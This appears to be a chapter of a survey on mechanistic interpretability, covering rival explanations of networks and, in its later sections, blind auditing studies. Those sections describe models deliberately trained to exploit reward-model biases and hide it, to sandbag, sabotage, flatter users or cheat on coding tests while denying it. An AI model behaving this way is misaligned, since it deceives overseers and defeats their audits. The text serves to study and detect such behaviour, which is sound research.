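A map with a perfect score may still be wrong if an incompatible map gets the same score. In the earlier addition example, changing one number in the source input was enough to distinguish the a + b map from the b + c map, because the network stored a + b. Suppose instead that a layer stores a, b and c in separate units and the output adds all three at once.

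Both maps now have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, meaning that the network gives the output they predict for every pair of inputs. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the a + b map predicts 9 + 3 = 12. When we change the first two units to add up to 9 and leave the third at 3, the network outputs 12. The b + c map predicts 1 + 12 = 13, and the network outputs 13 when we change the last two units to add up to 12. Both maps show the network computing a partial sum as a separate step, which it never does.

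Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single setting of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a lack of identifiability helps explain why interpretability results often generalise badly, since explanations that fit the same data equally well can give different predictions for new inputs.

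### Every explanation of a tiny network

The XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute it. The network is small enough for a computer to list its possible circuits and search widely for ways to interpret them.

They ran every possible subset of the units and connections as its own network, and 85 of these subsets, or circuits, computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.7. Each choice affects how we can read the next layer, so the possibilities multiply. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543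 in total.

They also worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They counted 56 formulas that build XOR from AND, OR and NOT, and tested two of them. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

| A, B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
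| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm's steps don't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), and the second's don't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). But if the network's hidden units keep all four inputs distinct, a researcher may be able to read either set of steps from them. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

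They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five units. Between the smallest and largest networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the denser circuits.

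The number of explanations fell when one network had to compute several gates at once, though only up to four gates. This is probably because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare units for alternative routes. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say whether they have more or fewer rival explanations for each task.

Rival maps can also pass unusually easily on the XOR network. Apart from small amounts of noise, the network has only four inputs, and so only 16 pairs of base and source. The test for circuits is also weak, because a circuit passes if it can produce the right output alone. If the network has several routes that are each sufficient, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination, then several of the 85 circuits may correctly describe different routes. They conflict only if a researcher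 presents each one as the route that the network depends on.

Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits when they examined only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Any of these could complete a working circuit from the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no working circuits or at least 3,209. The researchers accept that language models differ greatly from their networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

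Some evidence suggests that the problem of rival maps persists. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in how researchers analyse circuits and concludes that the evidence for a circuit does not hold up when those choices change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem with features, in which several distinct features seem to influence the same behaviour and researchers have no principled way to tell which is the real mechanism.

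### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Rival maps are even easier to find if the alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, can be as complicated as we like. Suppose someone claims that the addition network first finds the larger of a and b, then adds the smaller one and c. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), this algorithm takes the larger of a and b from the source, which is 5, and the other two numbers from the base, 1 and 3, so it predicts 5 + 1 + 3 = 9.

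An alignment map can make this prediction come true by sorting the first two units. It sorts the base's 1 and 2, the researcher replaces the 2 with 5, and the map puts the numbers back in their original order. The network then adds 1, 5 and 3 to get 9. The IIA is 100%, even though all the sorting happened in the alignment map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a suitable alignment map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions.

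| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The inputs are countable, as all finite texts are | The alignment map can treat each input separately |
| Different inputs give different states in every layer | A state reveals exactly which input produced it |
| In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it | A state that gives the required answer always exists |
| The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in order | Every variable has a place in the network |
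| The network solves the task | The outputs already match when nobody intervenes |

Because each state reveals its input, the alignment map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm and put each in its own slot. The researcher then replaces the value in one slot with the value from the source. The result is usually a combination that no input produces, so the alignment map can translate it back into any state, including one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Picking such a state for every combination of inputs gives an IIA of 100%.

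An alignment map of this kind is a huge lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to provide a distinct state for each input and some way of reaching each output. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting.

A linear alignment map uses the same directions for every input, so it can't work as a lookup table. Replacing the value along a direction in the addition network changes the output by a weighted sum of the differences in a, b and c. To match the algorithm that finds the larger number, the output would have to change by the difference between two maximums, and no fixed weighted sum equals that for all inputs. A linear map therefore fails for this algorithm, although it works for both a + b and b + c.

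The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a nonlinear alignment map, they reached an IIA of 100% at every model size, using models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task. The experiment succeeded even though these models violate the fifth assumption.

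Flexible maps can also remove evidence about where a computation happens. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm's variables well in the first layers but much less well in the third. This difference would normally suggest where the network stores those variables. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

The largest Pythia model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer alignment map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The linear maps may therefore have been tracking something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally.

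### When a linear map finds the wrong algorithm

Restricting researchers to linear maps is reasonable only if networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model. The restriction therefore has some support for pretrained language models.

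But linear maps can also match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested an algorithm that no competent model follows, in which sentences about a man take "is" and sentences about a woman take "are". A model's state may have one direction that distinguishes male from female subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely. An alignment map can combine the two into a single direction. Replacing the part of the state along that direction in a sentence about a man with the corresponding part from a sentence about a woman then also makes "are" more likely.

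They call the result a parasite feature and prove that linear maps can produce one whenever the two directions exist and the states are separated clearly enough. Rotations, which are more restricted, can also produce one under stricter conditions. Parasite features are a broader problem than the dormant pathways in the earlier dispute over subspace patching, because both directions can be active in normal use even though the model doesn't connect them in the way the algorithm requires.

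Some parasite features look plausible, unlike the rule about men and women. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it carries a one, as children learn to do. If so, replacing the carry variable in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map did.

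When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that this map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Later parts of the model might have compensated for some of the damage, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't need this variable to add. With the same technique, they could also make the presence of a carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition does.

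Moving a state around in the two dimensions gives another clue. For both of these variables, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For subject number (singular or plural), which the model does use, the two directions lined up. An absurd algorithm can also serve as a control. If the search finds it about as easily as the proposed algorithm, the proposed algorithm's high score is weak evidence.

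### Features from different random seeds

Researchers can get a rival map without a rival theory by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same activations with a different random seed. Joshi and colleagues point out that asking whether several methods converge on equivalent features doesn't require assuming that one true set of features exists.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. In a smaller model, Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none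 of the others.

Some features that weren't shared between runs were still easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a detection test. So a good description doesn't guarantee that another run would find the feature, and any single SAE probably misses some features that people would find meaningful.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to text such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable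 features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

The unstable features' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace. Two surveyors can describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. To see whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 features in general directions and 20 that lay in one plane. The SAEs found the first group in almost every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

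The choice of axes can matter. In the artificial data, the plane contained 20 particular features, and the SAEs mostly failed to find them. Any pair of axes will do if a network only uses the plane as a whole, but if it uses particular directions within the plane, an SAE can find the right plane and still give the wrong account of the network.

Feature instability depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained with the standard penalty on activity had almost no unstable features but reconstructed activations less well. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. It also reports that stable features could be predicted from a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869,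 so researchers may not always need to train several SAEs.

More training doesn't entirely solve the problem. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But stability is a useful control. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the earlier random-weights control on GPT-2, few features were stable, although some descriptions scored well. A stable feature can still be wrong, because every run may share the same bias.

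### Dictionary size and canonical units

Changing an SAE's size also changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find the network's true units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

They first moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already represented, so they could only be added in place of similar features.

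One way to test whether an SAE's features can be broken down is to train a second SAE on the first one's dictionary directions. In one such test, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So the features of a large SAE are often not atomic, and making the dictionary larger can take it further from basic units.

The penalty on activity helps explain why. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, with one active at a time. The penalty favours the larger SAE because its activations are sparser, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

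Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. A single "blue square" feature and separate "blue" and "square" features may describe images equally well, but the difference matters if a researcher claims that the network uses one of them. We could learn a direction for "blue" from circles alone, then add it to the state for a red square. If the network then treats the square as blue, that is evidence that it represents colour separately. An SAE with a feature for each combination of colour and shape gives no reason to expect this result.

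### Limits on complexity, new inputs and simplicity

Limiting the complexity of the alignment map is one way to address the problem of rival maps. But the right limit depends on how networks store information, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare this with the earlier dispute over how powerful a probe should be, which was never settled. A practical compromise is to report the IIA for maps of several levels of complexity and repeat the tests on an untrained copy of the network. The eight-layer map in the Pythia experiment fails this check because it scored nearly 100% on both the trained and untrained networks.

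Another reply is to require success on new inputs, which works well against lookup tables. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their alignment maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training, IIA was low. But the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters. Parasite features passed tests on held-out sentences and sums of the same kinds as those used to find them. For XOR, the only new inputs to try are noisy versions of the same four. And no input can distinguish the a + b and b + c maps in a network that holds a, b and c separately, because both maps always predict its output correctly.

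Researchers could also prefer the simplest account, which helps if they count the alignment map as part of it. The claim that the addition network finds the larger number then becomes more complex, because the alignment map has to do the sorting. But Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

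The simplest account may be false. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, doesn't seem to add numbers by carrying a one. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum, which is more complicated than carrying. Training doesn't reward a network for using the method that people would find easiest to describe. It's sensible to test the simplest account first, but experimental results should count for more than simplicity.

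### Treating equivalent maps as one

Some rival maps differ only in wording, so counting them separately exaggerates the problem. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "adds a to b" and "adds b to a" are equivalent. The a + b and b + c maps are not equivalent, even though both fit the network with three separate units, because a network that stores only a + b and c fits the first map but not the second.

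Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation to compare two models. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They check whether each model's activations are more like those of its own variants than like those of the other model. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants, and near 1 if there is no consistent difference, in which case the models appear to share an interpretation.

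The first test used networks with known algorithms. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted, and each had 100 implementations. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms. The score therefore reflected how much algorithms differed, as well as whether they matched.

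Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for the Mary and John sentences and Pythia models share another. Sun and Toneva's scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If results like these hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one, without writing down the algorithm before comparing the models.

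The method still needs other assumptions. Making the variants requires a known circuit, and a network may have many. The answer also depends on how detailed the interpretations are, because a vague interpretation fits more networks. If any alignment map is allowed, the theorem implies that almost every network implements almost every algorithm, which makes the comparison meaningless.

### Several maps for one network

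Philosophers of science have long accepted that several explanations of the same thing can coexist. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Explanations can also differ because they answer different questions or leave out different details. On this view, researchers should judge a map by whether it helps them predict or control the network, and needn't show that it is the only one. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the network's activations.

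This is a good reason to keep several maps, but not to stop comparing them, because maps with different purposes can still make conflicting predictions about the same intervention. The next table applies this distinction to the examples above.

| Rival accounts | When they conflict | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs use different directions in the same subspace | If someone claims that the network uses those particular directions | Change one direction at a time and compare the effects on later layers |
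| One feature for "blue square", or separate features for "blue" and "square" | If each is presented as what the network uses | Learn "blue" from circles and test it on squares |
| Two circuits that each compute XOR alone | If each is presented as the only route | Remove each from the full network, then both |
| Addition starts with a + b, or with b + c | If each partial sum is presented as a step in the computation | Look in the weights for a unit that computes the partial sum |
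| The model carries a one, or adds in some other way | Always, if both describe the same sums | Remove the proposed carry variable and test addition |

In the first three rows, both accounts may be right once the researchers state their claims more modestly. In the addition network, changing a + b changes the output by the same amount, and so does changing b + c, but it would be wrong to say that the network computes either sum as a step. Someone who only wants to control the output can use whichever map is more convenient, but anyone planning to remove a unit that computes a + b needs to know that no such unit exists.

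## Predicting behaviour and finding hidden behaviour with the map

Two maps can make the same predictions for every input tried so far and different predictions for the next one. If a researcher writes down what a map predicts before running the network, the result can show that the map is wrong. Explaining behaviour the researcher has already seen is a much easier test, because the researcher can adjust the explanation until it fits.

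### Predicting before the result is known

Suppose a model answers an English email in French, and a researcher looks for the cause among 50 features with promising labels. If each irrelevant feature has a 5% chance of fitting the case by coincidence, the chance that at least one of them fits is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Finding such a feature is almost no evidence. If the researcher instead names one feature and predicts what will happen on the next email that activates it, the chance of a coincidence is only 5%. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

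odds after = odds before × P(result | map is right) / P(result | map is wrong).

If a correct map predicts successfully 90% of the time and an incorrect one 5% of the time, one success multiplies the odds that the map is correct by 18. In the search through 50 features, an incorrect map would produce a success about 92% of the time, so the multiplier is at most 1/0.92, or about 1.09. Predicting in advance doesn't help if every rival map makes the same prediction, such as that the model will answer French emails in French.

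A fuller test might start with a map that describes a model as recognising French by common words such as "le" and "dans". If the map is right, the model should sometimes reply in English to French texts without those words. The researcher collects 200 French texts unlike those used to build the map, such as shopping lists and headlines rather than news articles. Before running the model, the researcher records which texts should get an English reply and how many wrong predictions would count against the map. Someone with no access to the model's internals also predicts the replies from the texts alone. The researcher then reports every prediction, including the failures.

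Suppose the model replies in English to 40 of the texts, and the map identifies 32 of them. If the person reading only the texts identifies 31 with the same number of false alarms, the map has added almost nothing. The map may still be accurate, because what it shows may be something anyone might guess, such as that short lists are difficult.

A 2026 proposal to treat interpretability as a form of model evaluation calls for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The claim about common words is falsifiable because the researcher has said which replies would count against it. It is reproducible if another researcher can derive the same predictions from the map, and predictive if those predictions hold on texts that nobody has yet run through the model. The proposal also expresses the hope that researchers who understand a model's weaknesses will be able to anticipate problems.

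### Predicting effects and errors on new inputs

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a small prediction of this kind. Two features in a language model were active on the word "green" and had similar descriptions. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature's strongest connections led to features for hex codes, which specify colours in web pages. If it represented green as a hex code, suppressing it should change the answer to a question about hex codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

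The researchers then tested whether connections help with such predictions more generally. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that feature. The score was 0 if it ranked the right feature first and 1 if last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

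| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the texts that activate a feature, the usual basis for describing it, worked only slightly better than guessing. The researchers chose features with similar descriptions, so ordinary cases should be easier. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

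A map can also predict something outside the model, such as what its training data contains. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written explanations. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. This is good evidence for their hypothesis, because the data might not have existed. Judging how often NLAs lead to the right cause would also require counting the hypotheses that were not confirmed.

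Another case suggests how a mechanism could predict errors on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations and an attribution graph both suggested that it had worked out 491 before seeing the tool's result and relied more on its own answer. If so, the model should give wrong answers when its own calculation is wrong and the tool is right. Researchers could test this on harder sums, predicting an error whenever the early activations contain a wrong answer. The predictions would need to beat a baseline that uses only each sum's difficulty.

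### Anthropic's auditing game

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. This is harder than testing a proposed explanation, because the auditors first have to work out what to look for.

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, auditors had to discover the motive behind a model's odd behaviour. The model had been trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the motive, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Four teams are too few to measure what each tool contributed,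 and people can't play again once they know the answer.

Researchers can run an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals won the auditing game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its results.

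The interpretability tools may also have worked partly as another way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these agents succeeded when their sparse autoencoder (SAE) had been trained on the same data as the model, including documents about the invented study, and failed when it hadn't. So the researchers replayed the game with an SAE and an NLA trained only on generic text. This time the auditor was a newer model that didn't know about the original game, so the win rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

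Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Without the NLA, they won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, that search worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

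The part of the NLA that writes explanations began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. It could have named the study using information in the activation or what it had already learned. One control would be to give it activations from a version of the model without the secret. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, the original explanation probably came from what it had already learned. In that case, the auditor would still have found the right answer, but the explanation would not accurately describe the activation.

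### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to compare tools on more than one hidden behaviour. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised admissions.

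The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times in each of the 13 set-ups, or 896 investigations per set-up.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model and don't use its internals. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues raw text instead of taking part in a conversation. In the assisted versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool, and the agent sees all the results.

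| Tool added to chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The five tools that used internals were SAE features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into predicted words. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same weaker training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

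Tools that use internals were very helpful in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent with chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. SAE features related to AI governance raised this to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, neither of which uses internals, each reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools using internals helped find this. Assisted user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

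Useful information didn't always lead the agent to the right answer, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't discover the cheating. The gap also affected tools that don't use the model's internals. Agents ignored unassisted text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available.

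AuditBench doesn't measure false accusations, because every model has a hidden behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. Steering towards honesty made some models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. An auditor that always reported something alarming would be useless in practice, so these tests also need models with no hidden behaviour. A clean report is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, because the agent's average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

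### Saboteurs, sandbaggers and implanted secrets

Another audit did include innocent models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who had two hours to judge five models without examining their internals. The researcher used about 2,100 automated test conversations per model, identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two models. On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one saboteur, because its summaries left out evidence from individual conversations. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the task was easier than AuditBench in that respect.

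Models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag, are harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors didn't use SAEs during the blind phase because training one for each model would have taken too long. After learning which models were sandbagging, the researchers tried existing SAEs and found some features that could be weak evidence of deliberate errors. They disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped during the game. Relevant features are much easier to recognise when the sandbagging models are already known.

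Implanted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates them by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeping only the main direction of the difference. This works because fine-tuning concentrates the change in that direction. An unwanted behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out, and there might be no earlier version of the model without it to use for comparison.

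### Neurons as detectors and auditing aids

Shone and Dunlap tested whether the neurons already in a model can replace trained tools. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a task using the texts that activate each neuron, its automated description and a readout of what it contributes to the output. This method required no labelled examples.

As noted earlier, the neurons detect harmful text better than text search does, which suggests that they provide information a simple search misses. Trained classifiers usually outperform the neurons, but that matters more to someone who has labelled examples and only wants the most accurate detector. For a new kind of harm with no examples yet, a neuron might be the better choice.

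Steering the model's behaviour through its neurons also worked about as well as using trained methods. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The test models included some with backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) and some in which narrow training had caused broader bad behaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours from the weights. Fine-tuning mostly seemed to reuse what neurons already did, which would let auditors reuse neuron descriptions from the original model. Like other methods that compare versions, this one requires access to the original.

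### The dispute over steering with SAEs

The best-known comparison of steering methods went badly for SAEs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether different methods could make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while still following an unrelated instruction. They used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts per layer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and combined the ratings as

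score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't follow the instruction gets no credit.

Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, a simple method that finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs also did worse at detecting concepts in text, on a test that included difficult cases where a related word had a different meaning.

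Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it used poor feature labels and the same steering strength for every feature. They instead matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a strength for each feature. With these changes, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting.

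The two studies partly answer different questions. AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well each method produces it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with the SAE and keep up to 50 matches between features and tags, after filtering out features that a separate score suggests will steer poorly. An SAE could have 50 excellent features and still lack suitable ones for most concepts a user might want. A fairer comparison would fix the list of concepts first and count a missing feature as a failure.

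Jørgensen and Hansen also think it is unfair to compare against prompting, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to study internal directions. But for someone who just wants text about baseball, prompting is easier and works better.

### From useful to accurate

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering is a causal experiment and that success would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label. This seems too strong, because a feature can steer well even when its label is wrong. Suppose a feature labelled "baseball" actually represents sports statistics. If raising it far enough makes the model write about batting averages, a judge looking for baseball will give it a high score. Similarly, in the earlier controls, SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed close to random values edited facts about as well as fully trained ones.

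An accurate description can also be useless for a particular task. The hex-code feature responds to green, but suppressing it won't change what the model says about grass. In the audit of the model that cheated at programming, the SAE pointed to the right subject, but the agent still failed. Text completion's success rate rose from about 35% to 58% when a second model wrote the prompts, although the technique hadn't changed. An audit's success rate therefore depends on the auditor as well as the tool.

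It is still useful to judge maps by how well they work on practical tasks, because researchers can easily find their own explanations convincing, and a task gives a result that doesn't depend on their opinion. Practical tasks also allow a comparison with simpler methods such as prompting or text search, which tests of reconstruction and readability don't. Without that comparison, a tool can look successful on tasks that a simpler method does better.

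But prompting's lead on AuditBench is not a good reason to stop developing tools that use a model's internals. Researchers can measure success only on tasks with known answers, while auditors worry most about behaviour that nobody planted. A tool developed on implanted secrets may depend on traces that fine-tuning leaves. The best tool may also change as models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so methods that read only a model's outputs may become less reliable.

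It makes sense to choose a tool for its results on the task at hand, but those results are evidence that its map is accurate only if a wrong map would probably have failed. The prediction about hex codes meets this condition fairly well, because suppressing a feature that represented only the word "green" should also have affected the question about grass. Making a model write about baseball doesn't meet it, because a feature for sports statistics could do the same. A better test would be to steer with the supposed baseball feature while the model writes about a baseball player's childhood. The text should say more about the game if the feature represents baseball, and include more numbers if it represents sports statistics.

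## Applying the acceptance standards of engineered systems

A map can help with a task and still be wrong, so usefulness alone is a weak reason to accept one. Engineers use a stricter standard for circuits, checking each part against a written requirement and then checking that the assembled parts match the design. A trained network can meet some of these requirements but not others, depending partly on how it was trained.

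### How engineers verify a circuit

A one-bit full adder adds three binary digits, one from each of two numbers and a carry from the previous column. Its sum output is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 when at least two are. These two rules fully specify what the adder must compute. Three inputs give only 8 cases, so an engineer can test the adder on all of them before connecting it to anything else.

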